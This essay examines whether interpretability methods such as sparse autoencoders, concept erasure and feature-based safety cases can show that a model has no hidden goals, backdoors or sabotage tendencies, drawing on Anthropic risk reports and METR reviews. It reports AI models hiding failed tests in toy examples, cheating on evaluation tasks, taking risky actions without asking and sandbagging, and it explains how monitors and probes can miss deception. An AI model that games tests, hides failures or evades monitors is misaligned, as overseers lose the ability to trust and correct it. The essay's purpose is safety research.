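A feature list can also change abruptly when someone rewords a prompt. In an example from *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026), the strongest features for a request about cultivating a pathogen concern pathogens. When the request is reworded with synonyms, the strongest features concern workplace culture. A safety check that relied on the strongest features would have blocked the first version and allowed the second.

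Such changes were common in the five families of small open models that they tested. They compared the 20 strongest features before and after a change to the text, and measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number that appear on either list. Replacing one word with a synonym could reduce the average overlap across layers to 0.37 for GPT-2's SAE and 0.78 for the SAE of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Some of this presumably reflects changes in the models' own processing, since GPT-2's next-token prediction changed after 21% of these substitutions.

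Ladner and Althoff then bounded the error itself. For each sentence, they took the activations that its reworded versions produced at a layer and built a region around them, which also contains many activations that nobody had observed. A verifier, which is software that proves statements about every point in a region, looked for the smallest $\delta$ it could prove to satisfy

$$\max_i |e_i| \le \delta \quad \text{for every activation in the region}$$

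For layer 1 of GPT-2, $\delta$ was below 1. This still allows a large total error, because GPT-2's activations have 768 entries. If every entry of $e$ were as large as 1, the norm of $e$ would be $\sqrt{768}$, or about 28, and it could move a readout with a norm of 2 by as much as 55. The bounds for later layers were larger. The researchers also found actual inputs on which the error was large, so the large bounds weren't only due to the verifier overestimating the error.

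When Ladner and Althoff retrained an SAE for layer 6 with the bound in its training loss, the bound fell by about 90% and the SAE had 81% fewer active features. Still, the verifier could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that they would stay among the strongest when the wording changed.

Ladner and Althoff haven't yet verified a whole model. They would have to show that every output one block of the network can produce falls within the region they verified for the next block, and at layer 6 their regions were still about five times too small. Their guarantees also apply only near particular sentences. A tight bound there would rule out a large hidden variable in the error, but not a small one, or one that becomes active only on a very different prompt. They warn that a list of features can be faithful to the model and still be incomplete, and add that an error which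 stays large despite retraining is a sign that the dictionary has too few features.

One could also vary the omitted parts directly. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) looks for circuits, the subnetworks responsible for a behavior. It gives provable guarantees over continuous ranges of inputs and of the values researchers substitute for other parts of the network. Ordinary circuit research tests only a sample of these substituted values. But someone still has to choose the ranges, and the guarantees don't cover values outside them. According to Ladner and Althoff, this work covers vision models, so it doesn't yet help audit language models.

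### Estimating the typical effect

If worst-case bounds are too loose, one can instead estimate how the omitted part will usually behave, without a guarantee. Gross and colleagues suggested this as a way around the accumulation of errors. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for doing this in networks with random weights. The method starts with the mean and covariance of the inputs, rather than running individual inputs through the network. It then uses the weights to calculate the same statistics at each layer, along with others that measure how far the values depart from a bell curve.

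On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events. In an audit, a calculation from the weights could in principle detect a trigger too rare to turn up in a sample of prompts.

But the method ignores any structure that its statistics don't capture. This works for random weights, which have little structure. A hidden objective is a kind of structure, though, so an auditor who used the method to estimate the omitted part's effects might be assuming that no such objective is there. She could conclude that a harmful output is unlikely if the omitted part behaves like noise, but she couldn't rule out that it contains a goal.

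### Erasing the property

Instead of showing that a property is absent, researchers can remove it and prove that it's gone, at least for readers of a certain kind. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, does this for linear probes. Let $Z$ be the class that an activation $x$ belongs to, such as "deceptive" or "honest". Belrose and colleagues proved in *LEACE* (2023) that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation:

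$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid Z = j] = \mathbb{E}[x] \quad \text{for every class } j$$

This holds for every loss that is convex in the probe's output, including the usual one based on log-probabilities. By Jensen's inequality, a probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss at that class's average activation. If every class has the same average activation, the probe gives the same output there for every class, so its average loss is no lower than if it ignored the input and always gave that output.

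LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the activations:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[x])$$

Here $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ picks out the directions in which the class averages then differ, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that this removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no property.

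When a linear probe fails, an auditor usually has to worry that she trained it badly. The theorem removes that worry because no linear probe can succeed on the edited activations. However, the theorem applies only to the population of examples from which she calculated the averages. If all her examples of deception are about money, the two averages may still differ for deception about code. She also needs labeled examples, which are hard to get for strategic deception.

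The restriction to linear probes is more serious. In the small network that reports whether two signs match, the first layer's average activation is $(0, 0)$ for both the matching and the mismatched cases. The condition therefore already holds, and LEACE would change nothing, yet the network still gives the right answer. Making a property undetectable to linear probes doesn't necessarily stop a network from using it.

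Even a linear score can help rank answers when its average is the same for honest and deceptive ones. Suppose that honest answers always score 0, while deceptive ones score 1 nine times out of ten and $-9$ the rest of the time. Both averages are 0, so the theorem applies. Yet if we pick one answer of each kind, the deceptive one scores higher 90% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes this point in general terms. It also distinguishes equal averages overall from equal averages within each kind of task. An auditor who cares about coding sessions would want the averages to be equal within those sessions.

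Erasing a property at every layer can damage the model badly. Belrose and colleagues removed all linear information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of several language models. The loss of the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, an early model from Meta, rose from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte of text. Erasing random directions had almost no effect. A baseline that uses only each token's overall frequency has a loss of 2.90, so the erasure removed more than half of the model's advantage over that baseline. Erasing a narrower property would probably do less damage, because parts of speech matter in nearly every sentence, but the researchers didn't test this.

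One conjecture is that nobody can hide a property from every nonlinear function of the activations without ruining the activations, unless they know in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, a network could store the property in encrypted form.

Most erasure methods don't come with a theorem, and researchers usually judge them by whether the unwanted output stops. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) checked how much this test proves in image-generating models. They took models that no longer drew a concept when asked, and added a few dozen SAE feature directions from the original, unedited model to their activations. A detector then found bicycles in every test image for four of the five erasure methods tested on bicycles. With those four methods, adding matched random directions instead produced no bicycles. Monet's paintings never came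 back with any of six methods, and Pikachu appeared in at most 25% of images.

The added directions carried information about bicycles, so the edited model may have drawn on what the researchers supplied, and the result doesn't prove that the bicycle had been in the model all along. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this. They also say that a failure to restore a concept applies only to the direction and strength tested, so the Monet result doesn't prove that the concept is gone. The bicycle result does show that a model that no longer produces something when asked can still be able to produce it with a small internal intervention.

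### Running only the features

If the auditor can't show that the reconstruction error is harmless, the developer could discard it by replacing the activation at each layer with its reconstruction and deploying the resulting model. The toy coding assistant would then compute $y = a - 2$ and report every failed test, because the variable that made it hide failures would be gone.

In a 2025 post, Neel Nanda doubted that interpretability could ever reliably rule out deception. In a discussion of the post, a commenter argued that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out any deception circuit in the remaining 0.1%. With luck, the result would still be capable enough for useful work such as safety research. Another participant agreed in principle but knew of no explanation that covered more than about 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers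 had tried to explain.

Nanda objected to the word "understand". He thought SAE reconstructions could carry a lot of hidden information, for example in the exact strengths of the features or in features that don't quite mean what their labels suggest.

A variant of the toy assistant shows how this could happen. Its activation has a single entry $a$, which is 0 when the tests passed, 4 when they failed, and 4.3 when they failed and the user promises to ship the code unread. One feature, "tests failed", rebuilds $a$ perfectly, so $e$ is always zero. The network mentions a failure when $y$ is positive:

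$$y = (a - 2) - 30\,\text{ReLU}(a - 4.2)$$

- User will check: $a = 4$, so $y = 2$ and it mentions the failure.
- User will ship the code unread: $a = 4.3$, so $y = 2.3 - 3 = -0.7$ and it hides the failure.

Discarding the error doesn't remove the extra information here, because that information is in the feature's strength. The developer could round every strength to a few fixed levels, which would prevent this particular trick but reduce performance further. Nanda acknowledged that a stricter definition of understanding might solve the problem. He would still worry about what could emerge from a very long list of rules that each make sense separately, and about a superintelligent system hiding things on purpose. His main concern was whether anyone could reach 99.9% at all.

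That concern seems justified, because running a model on activations rebuilt from features can currently raise its loss a lot. *Interactions between crosscoder features* measures how much of a layer's contribution remains when its activations are replaced this way. The score is 1 if the loss doesn't change and 0 if it is as bad as zeroing the layer's MLP. It fell from over 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last. If the normal loss were 2 and zeroing raised it to 4, a score of 0.13 would mean a loss of 3.74. This crosscoder had only 1,536 features, so a larger one would probably do better. But these scores come from replacing activations at one layer at a time, and replacing them at every layer would presumably raise the loss more.

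An easier option is to run both models and have a person review any answer on which they disagree. This would catch the original toy assistant but not the variant. If the rebuilt model is much worse than the original, though, the two will disagree constantly because of the rebuilt model's ordinary errors.

If the developer runs the simplified model instead of the original, the discarded error can't influence the model in use. This replacement can't show that the original model had no hidden goal, and some combination of the remaining features might still amount to a hidden goal.

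### Trying to train the capability

An auditor can test a claim that a network lacks a capability without using the feature model. She fine-tunes the network (trains it a little further) on examples of the task and checks whether it learns to succeed. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of the whole network, so it can use whatever the reconstruction error contains without anyone having to find or label it first.

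Suppose a model scores 20% on a chemistry exam, and training it on 50 answers about other topics in chemistry raises its score to 70%. Fifty answers can't teach that much chemistry, so the model almost certainly had the knowledge already. If the score stays at 20%, the model may lack the knowledge, or the training may have failed to bring it out. To tell which, the auditor can take a model that does know chemistry, train it to fail the exam unless it sees a password, and check whether the same 50 answers restore its score. This measures how sensitive the method is to hidden knowledge, so she can interpret a score that stays at 20% the same way she would interpret a search that finds nothing.

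Such tests are worth taking seriously because some have recovered what seemed to be missing. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which light fine-tuning brought back concepts that an image model had supposedly lost. The evidence for language models is more mixed. In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging audit, the auditors found the sandbagging model they had missed earlier once they could train the models, but they still misjudged most of the five models.

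An auditor who trains the model only by rewarding good answers will have nothing to reward if it never makes a real attempt. Training on worked solutions avoids this problem, but she needs to have the solutions, and she may not want to write them for the most dangerous capabilities.

If fine-tuning fails to get a model to do a task, that supports a claim such as "this model can't do the task, even after training on 1,000 worked examples". It also suggests that a user with similar resources couldn't unlock the capability, though someone with far more data or a better method might. Fine-tuning gives little evidence about goals, because most capable models would probably learn to deceive if someone trained them to, whether or not they tended to deceive before.

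Under standard cryptographic assumptions, it is even possible to plant behavior in some networks that no efficient test can find.

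## How do developers and safety arguments use claims of absence?

Developers use claims of absence, along with other evidence, to argue that a model is safe enough to deploy. Interpretability researchers had hoped to show from a complete list of features that a model would never deceive anyone. Nobody has such a list for a large model, so developers publish narrower claims, which rely heavily on behavioral tests, monitoring and what the developer knows about the model's training.

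### Listing every feature

Elhage and colleagues described the original hope in their 2022 work on superposition. They wanted to be confident that a model would never do things like deliberately deceive people, and they thought the most promising path was to identify all of its features. A researcher with a complete list could make statements about the whole network, because everything in $N$ would also be in $L$. She could also find dangers that nobody had thought to look for.

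Chris Olah, who worked on that paper, returned to the idea a year later in *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023). He wanted to support claims such as "a model will never lie". Machine learning researchers normally measure average performance over some distribution of inputs, but this claim covers the worst case, including inputs unlike any they tested. Olah thought going through a complete set of features might cover all of a model's behavior "in some sense", but called the idea vague and highly speculative.

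He also chose to start from the network's parts instead of searching for deception directly because people who start with a hypothesis easily find misleading support for it. For example, a linear probe can predict dog heads from an image classifier layer that detects snouts, fur and eyes, even if the network only builds its dog-head detector in a later layer.

Even a complete list of features wouldn't be enough, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledged. They didn't expect to show that a model has no deception feature, because a model that understands the world has to represent deception. They hoped to make subtler claims, such as that none of the model's deception features take part in certain circuits.

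A harmful circuit may not contain a deception feature at all. Suppose a coding model has a feature $t$ that is 1 when the tests failed, a feature $u$ that is 1 when the user is unlikely to read the details, and a feature $o$ that makes the model leave details out. All three are useful and none sounds dangerous. Two networks could connect them differently:

$$o = \text{ReLU}(u - t) \qquad\qquad o = \text{ReLU}(u + t - 1)$$

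- User unlikely to read the details, tests passed: the first network gives $o = 1$ and keeps its report short. The second gives $o = 0$ and reports everything.
- User unlikely to read the details, tests failed: the first network gives $o = 0$ and reports the failure. The second gives $o = 1$ and leaves it out.

The feature lists are identical, so an auditor who checked each feature separately would approve both networks. She would also have to check the connections between features, and there are far more of those. A dictionary with 34 million features, like the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, has about 580 trillion possible pairs. Olah hoped that features would belong to families, such as one for each word in each language, so that researchers could study a family at a time. He also considered having AI systems do the work, but worried about trusting one model to audit another.

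A feature's label can also mislead in the other direction. When Anthropic suppressed features for security risks and unsafe code in Claude Mythos Preview, the model took more aggressive actions, apparently because it had been using those features to recognize what it shouldn't do. And if Lewis Smith is right about tacit goals, some of what an auditor cares about would not appear on any list of features.

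### A safety case that relies on monitored features

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. In a 2024 post published by Anthropic, Roger Grosse sketched a possible safety case for models at ASL-4, a level in the company's safety policy that it had not yet defined. He imagined a model so capable that its developer couldn't rule out sabotage, such as planting subtle vulnerabilities in code or giving misleading summaries of experiments. All the evidence in the sketch is hypothetical, and Grosse assumes that the experiments turn out well.

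The imaginary developer would proceed as follows:

1. Train SAEs or something similar on every layer, and list human concepts related to sabotage, such as deception, secret agendas and malign plans.
2. Find candidate features for these concepts. A weaker model labels all the features, and researchers look for ones that become active when they instruct or steer the model to misbehave.
3. Sort the candidates by hand. Deception is of "moderate concern", because a single instance usually does little harm. An intent to carry out a harmful plan is of "high concern".
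4. Monitor both groups while people use the model. An active high-concern feature ends the session. If that happens more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.
5. Never use these features in training, so that the model doesn't learn to keep them inactive.

The central claim is that the model can't sabotage an organization or undermine the people overseeing it without setting off the monitor:

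$$\text{sabotage} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{some monitored feature is active}$$

It follows that if no monitored feature is active, there is no sabotage. This is the kind of completeness premise an auditor should want. It covers only one kind of reasoning, so the developer doesn't need to know everything else in the network.

Much of the evidence comes from three hypothetical test models that researchers would train to be misaligned in the ways they consider most plausible. In the imagined results, at least one monitored feature is active every time a test model misbehaves, and none is active in benign situations. Deactivating the features also prevents the harmful behavior, which suggests that they help cause it. In another imagined test, a red team that knows the method but not the specific features builds more misaligned models, and a blue team catches all of them.

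Grosse separately considers models that behave well only during tests. Researchers would tell the model either that this was a test or that nobody was monitoring it, and would strengthen features related to truth so that it acted as though it believed what they said. If its scores didn't rise and it never misbehaved when it seemed to believe it was unmonitored, they would conclude that it hadn't been pretending. This is another null result, and it depends on the steering having worked. Grosse warns that the model might notice something odd about its altered activations, or behave differently because of them.

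The sketch doesn't assume that SAE features are the units the model actually computes with, which is sensible, since nobody has shown that they are. A feature that reliably activates during sabotage is useful even if it is a crude summary of what the network is doing. But Grosse concedes that the method probably works well only if a consistent set of features or circuits explains the model's reasoning, and he doesn't know how far that is true.

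### How many examples does a backdoor need?

Missing features are the most obvious threat to this argument, and Grosse has an ingenious response to them. A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Let $n_b$ be the number of training examples an attacker needs to plant one, and $n_f$ the number of examples an SAE needs to learn a feature. If the developer trains the SAE on a share $\varphi$ of the model's original training data, it should see enough examples of the backdoor as long as

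$$\varphi\, n_b \ge n_f$$

Suppose a model needs 500 examples to learn a backdoor and an SAE needs 100 to learn a feature. The developer then has to train the SAE on at least 20% of the data, and preferably 30%, since a random 20% would contain fewer than 100 of the backdoor examples about half the time. Grosse expects a deliberately designed backdoor to need fewer examples than misalignment that arises naturally. If so, an SAE that can learn the backdoor's features should also be able to learn those of natural misalignment.

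If a backdoor takes only 50 examples, though, even the complete data contains too few for the SAE. The number of examples an SAE needs also depends on its dictionary size. Suppose the model trained on 10 trillion tokens and the backdoor's feature is active on 10 tokens in each of the 500 examples. The feature is then active on one in every 2 billion training tokens. If the pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet's SAEs holds, the developer would need nearly 2 billion working features for an even chance of finding the backdoor's feature, more than 100 times as many as the largest of those dictionaries had.

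The comparison with natural misalignment seems plausible for goals that a model picks up from its training text, but it may not hold for goals that develop later, while the developer rewards the model for completing tasks. Such a goal might not correspond to any set of examples in that text. Even when the SAE learns the right feature, someone still has to recognize it as dangerous.

Grosse acknowledges these difficulties. He writes that missing features seem "hard to deal with", especially for backdoors planted by tampering with the training data, and that the experiment might not give numbers that make the method practical. He also thinks that whether a feature is dangerous may depend on its circuit, that features may change over a long conversation, and that real misalignment may work differently from the test models. He thinks none of the post's sketches fully succeeds, and he is right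 about this one, though it does help a developer decide what to measure.

### Is a feature that was needed every time always needed?

A commenter in a forum discussion of the sketch objected to how it uses ablation. If deactivating a feature stops the sabotage in every test model, that shows the feature was necessary in those cases, but the safety case depends on it being necessary in every case. Sabotage could also come from another combination of features, a feature the SAE missed, or a mechanism that features don't describe well. The commenter expected the evidence to get weaker as models became more capable and gained more ways to cause harm.

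The objection is logically correct. It is also hard to answer with more data from the same three test models, because a method that finds all three targets could still miss almost two thirds of targets in general.

Another commenter replied with an estimate instead of a proof. Suppose researchers found a feature that was necessary for every instance of misbehavior across a diverse and realistic set of test models, and did so with very little fitting to those instances. The commenter would then be more than about 80% confident that it would catch any particular sabotage attempt by a scheming model at this level. If catching an attempt leads to a shutdown, at most a fifth of the risk remains:

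$$1 - 0.8 = 0.2$$

A fivefold reduction in risk is valuable, and a developer could achieve it without showing that sabotage is impossible. But the 80% is one person's judgment, and the same commenter thought researchers were unlikely to find a feature that met both conditions. The feature might also raise too many false alarms, or the test models might coordinate to misbehave only through one particular feature, so that the real model could use another. The commenter thought such coordination would be hard for models at that level, but wanted it tested.

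Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, an interpretability researcher, asked how anyone would find the high-concern features, which must be almost completely inactive in ordinary use. If a model has 10 million conversations a day and the developer can tolerate five false alarms a year, a feature can be wrongly active in only about one conversation in 700 million. An SAE learns a feature from inputs that activate it, and the model that labels the feature also relies on such inputs. An SAE trained on ordinary text is therefore less likely to learn the features that would make good alarms.

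Goldowsky-Dill suggested several ways around this:

- Learn the features from the model before its safety training and hope that they still work afterwards.
- Run the model on transcripts of harmful behavior that it didn't write, and learn from those activations.
- Tell the model to behave badly. This probably isn't sufficient, because a developer doesn't want a model that takes catastrophic actions even when someone tells it to.
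- Steer the model toward bad behavior by changing its activations.

Features of moderate concern are easier to find. A model may lie harmlessly when it plays a shady car salesman, and a deception feature learned there might also be active when it assures a user that sabotaged code is safe. All these approaches rely on a feature transferring from the situations researchers studied to the ones they worry about. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers could get enough evidence to consider this likely, but would struggle to be highly confident. In the party game, Gemma's deception features stayed inactive during most of the lies, which suggests that researchers should test for transfer every time.

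A reply defending the sketch agreed that this was an open problem and suggested combining features. A feature for intending to carry out a harmful plan is presumably active when a model writes about Voldemort, so the alarm could sound only when that feature is active and a feature attributing the thoughts to a fictional character is inactive. That would reduce false alarms, but the alarm would also miss a model that pursued a real plan while playing a character.

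### What Anthropic claims about its models

In 2025, Anthropic began publishing arguments of this general kind for its actual models, but they don't rest mainly on features. Anthropic (2025) presented its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 as an example of the evidence it expected to need for more capable models. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the pilot. According to METR's summary (2025), Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks, was "not capable of reliably hiding its reasoning", and was unlikely to have dangerous goals.

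The February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 is more detailed. Anthropic distinguishes coherent misaligned goals, which a model would pursue across many situations, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in some. The main claims of absence and their stated limits are as follows:

| What Opus 4.6 supposedly lacks | Wording | Stated basis or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous goals across many situations | "found no evidence" | Simulated scenarios, interpretability, monitoring of trial use and outside tests |
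| More worrying misbehavior in particular situations | "have not seen evidence" | No known way to rule it out in untested scenarios |
| Deliberate underperformance | "did not see evidence of sandbagging" | Harder to rule out on tests of sabotage ability |
| Secret reasoning hidden in visible text | "no signs of steganographic reasoning" | Paraphrasing its written reasoning didn't hurt its performance on math problems |
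| The ability to hide goals from the assessment | "very unlikely to be capable" | Examining the model's internals alone can't settle it |

Most of these phrases describe what the investigators saw, which is the right way to report a null result. Anthropic uses stronger wording when it draws conclusions. It considers the results enough to rule out dangerous coherent goals "with high but not perfect confidence", and then assesses the remaining risks on the assumption that the model "does not have" them. That part is headed "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals", and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from the same month has the same heading. A reader who sees only the heading would miss both the qualification and the evidence.

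Anthropic observed that Opus 4.6 was sometimes overeager, for instance taking risky actions without asking, and found that the simple goal of completing its tasks explained this well. It concluded that the pattern didn't suggest a more specific dangerous goal. That conclusion is fair but needs particular caution, because a good explanation of the known misbehavior can't rule out another goal that hasn't yet shown in the model's behavior. Anthropic handles the narrower kind of misalignment better, since it assumes that some rare cases remain undiscovered and asks whether its safeguards would contain them.

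Interpretability plays a modest part in this. Researchers spent several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation of the model, partly by hand and partly with semi-automated tools. Anthropic considers it "likely, though not certain" that this would have caught coherent misaligned goals active in a broad variety of contexts, but doesn't think it likely to have caught misalignment that was inactive in the contexts the researchers studied. These statements are useful because they give a rough idea of how sensitive the search was, and to what kinds of misalignment. But they are judgments, and "likely" could mean 60% or 95%. If a reader initially put the probability of broadly active misaligned goals at 10%, a null result would lower it to about 4% if "likely" means 60%, or 0.6% if it means 95%, ignoring false alarms.

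Anthropic also tested parts of its auditing process on models with known problems. In one exercise, an automated audit found 7 of 10 planted behaviors. Among its misses was a model quietly doing poor safety research. Another exercise used four models that had become misaligned in realistic versions of the company's own training. The audit rated all four as worse than the normal versions, but a brief human review also found some concerning behavior in the normal versions. In a third, a person and an automated agent identified three saboteur models and cleared two innocent ones, but nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. None of the tested models was as capable as Opus 4.6, and Anthropic says its most capable models are the most likely to evade detection.

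The stated coverage of the tools can be quite narrow. *White-Box Interpretability*, a guide to the methods Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE trained on a version of the model saved during its later training. The SAE covers a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. An auditor who finds nothing with this SAE has searched only that layer, whereas Grosse's imaginary developer had SAEs on every layer.

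Interpretability also helped Anthropic check whether Mythos behaved well only because it recognized tests. A probe detected awareness of being tested between 8% and 17% of the time. When researchers suppressed this awareness, the model cooperated somewhat more with harmful requests, but the effects on deception and power-seeking were limited. This is some reassurance about deception, but nobody knows how much of the awareness the researchers removed. The small effect could mean that test awareness doesn't matter much or that most of it was still there.

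For the same model, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) has separate sections on opaque reasoning and on keeping secrets, two capabilities a model would need in order to hide a goal. Testing for such capabilities is a reasonable supplement to searching for the goal, because any goal is easier to detect in a model that can't keep a secret.

### What outside reviewers found

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rated the main claims about Opus 4.6 separately. METR agreed that Anthropic had found no evidence of dangerous coherent goals, but was "uncertain" about the claim that the model couldn't have hidden such goals from the assessment. The second claim is about how sensitive the search was, and a reader needs both claims to conclude that the goals are probably absent.

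METR's main objection was that the assessment wasn't sensitive enough. It knew of some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's tests hadn't caught, and inferred that there might be more. In METR's tests of how long a task each model could complete, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and its predecessor in 5, although METR's methods differed somewhat between the two. Opus 4.6 also cheated in more than 10% of runs on a separate set of long programming tasks. METR was also concerned that the model could recognize artificial scenarios, which would make good behavior in them less informative.

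METR noted, as a minor point, that Anthropic never specified what kind or frequency of misbehavior would count as a sign of dangerous goals. This seems more important than that, because unless someone says in advance what the search would find if the goals were there, people can interpret nearly any result as a null result.

The weakness matters most where Anthropic relies on the claim of absence. Anthropic rated how much the model's lack of harmful tendencies reduced the risk from each of eight ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe. It gave a "strong" rating for three: doing poor safety research, tampering with the training data of future models, and sabotaging decisions in governments. METR criticized the arguments about these three for depending on an assessment that wasn't sensitive enough. For poor safety research, Anthropic rated monitoring as a weak protection and listed no moderate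 or strong protection besides the lack of harmful tendencies, so the argument depends almost entirely on that claim. Anthropic's automated audit had also missed poor safety research in one test where the behavior was planted.

METR nevertheless agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR saw an unredacted report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but that power led to only one change, the rewording of a minor point. After Anthropic revised its report in March, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones.

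Claims that a model lacks a capability have had similar problems. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher, partly on the grounds that none of the 16 employees it surveyed thought it could. METR pointed out that five of them had at first said this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers when someone followed up. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR judged that the February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI systems automating research.

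Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's second risk report. The company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological risks. A lack of alarms during such a gap is weak evidence that nothing dangerous happened.

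### Can interpretability prove a negative?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards for powerful models. The usual argument for looking inside a model is that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could give whatever answers its developers wanted, but faking the computations behind those answers would be much harder.

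Neel Nanda once believed this too but no longer does. In a reply to Amodei's essay, he accepted that behavior alone is an unreliable guide but argued that interpretability has equally basic problems. SAEs miss things, researchers have no ground truth to measure their progress against, and a capable model might learn to make its computations hard to read. The hardest problem he raised was how to prove a negative. An auditor who finds no deception circuit has to know that she didn't overlook one, and nobody knows whether that requires understanding 90% of the model or 99.99%. He was more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but thought that failing to show it "tells us little".

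Nanda seems right about high reliability, which he loosely defines as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. To support that figure at 95% confidence with planted targets alone, a search would have to catch about 3,000 different ones without a miss, and AuditBench has 14 kinds of behavior. But the strength of the evidence from a search that finds nothing depends on the target, so "tells us little" is too strong as a general rule. If Anthropic is right that several weeks of investigation would probably have caught a goal active in many contexts, finding no such goal is decent evidence against that kind of goal and very weak evidence against a backdoor.

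There is also an argument for Amodei's side. A commenter on Nanda's post pointed out that companies work hard to make their models sound friendly, so a model's statements about itself have been heavily shaped to look good, while its activations may have been shaped less. The advantage of searching activations would shrink if developers began to train models on the results, which is why Grosse's developer never does so.

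Nanda and Amodei disagree less than it first appears. Both want more interpretability research, and Nanda corrected his post to say that Amodei hadn't called interpretability the only path to reliable safeguards. Nanda also allowed that a major breakthrough, perhaps by future AI researchers, could prove him wrong. For now, he would use interpretability as one of several defenses, along with reading a model's written reasoning, setting traps for it and questioning separate copies of it to find inconsistencies. Interpretability can be imperfect and still useful in this role if it catches some problems the other methods miss.

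How much a probe adds depends on how it is combined with other checks. Nanda suggests running probes first because they take little compute, and using a more compute-intensive check, such as another model reading the written reasoning, only when a probe responds. Suppose the probe catches 80% of deceptive conversations, the second check catches 90%, and their misses are independent. If both checks cover every conversation and either can flag it, together they catch $1 - 0.2 \times 0.1 = 98\%$. If the second runs only when the first responds, they catch $0.8 \times 0.9 = 72\%$, because conversations the probe misses don't get the second check. This arrangement uses less compute, but millions of times a day it treats a probe's lack of response as a claim that deception is absent.

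A developer can measure how risky that is by also sending a random sample of the passed conversations to the second check. If the check misses 10% of deceptive conversations and finds none in a sample of 100,000, then at 95% confidence fewer than about 3.3 in 100,000 passed conversations are deceptive. With a million conversations a day, more than 30 deceptive ones could still pass every day.
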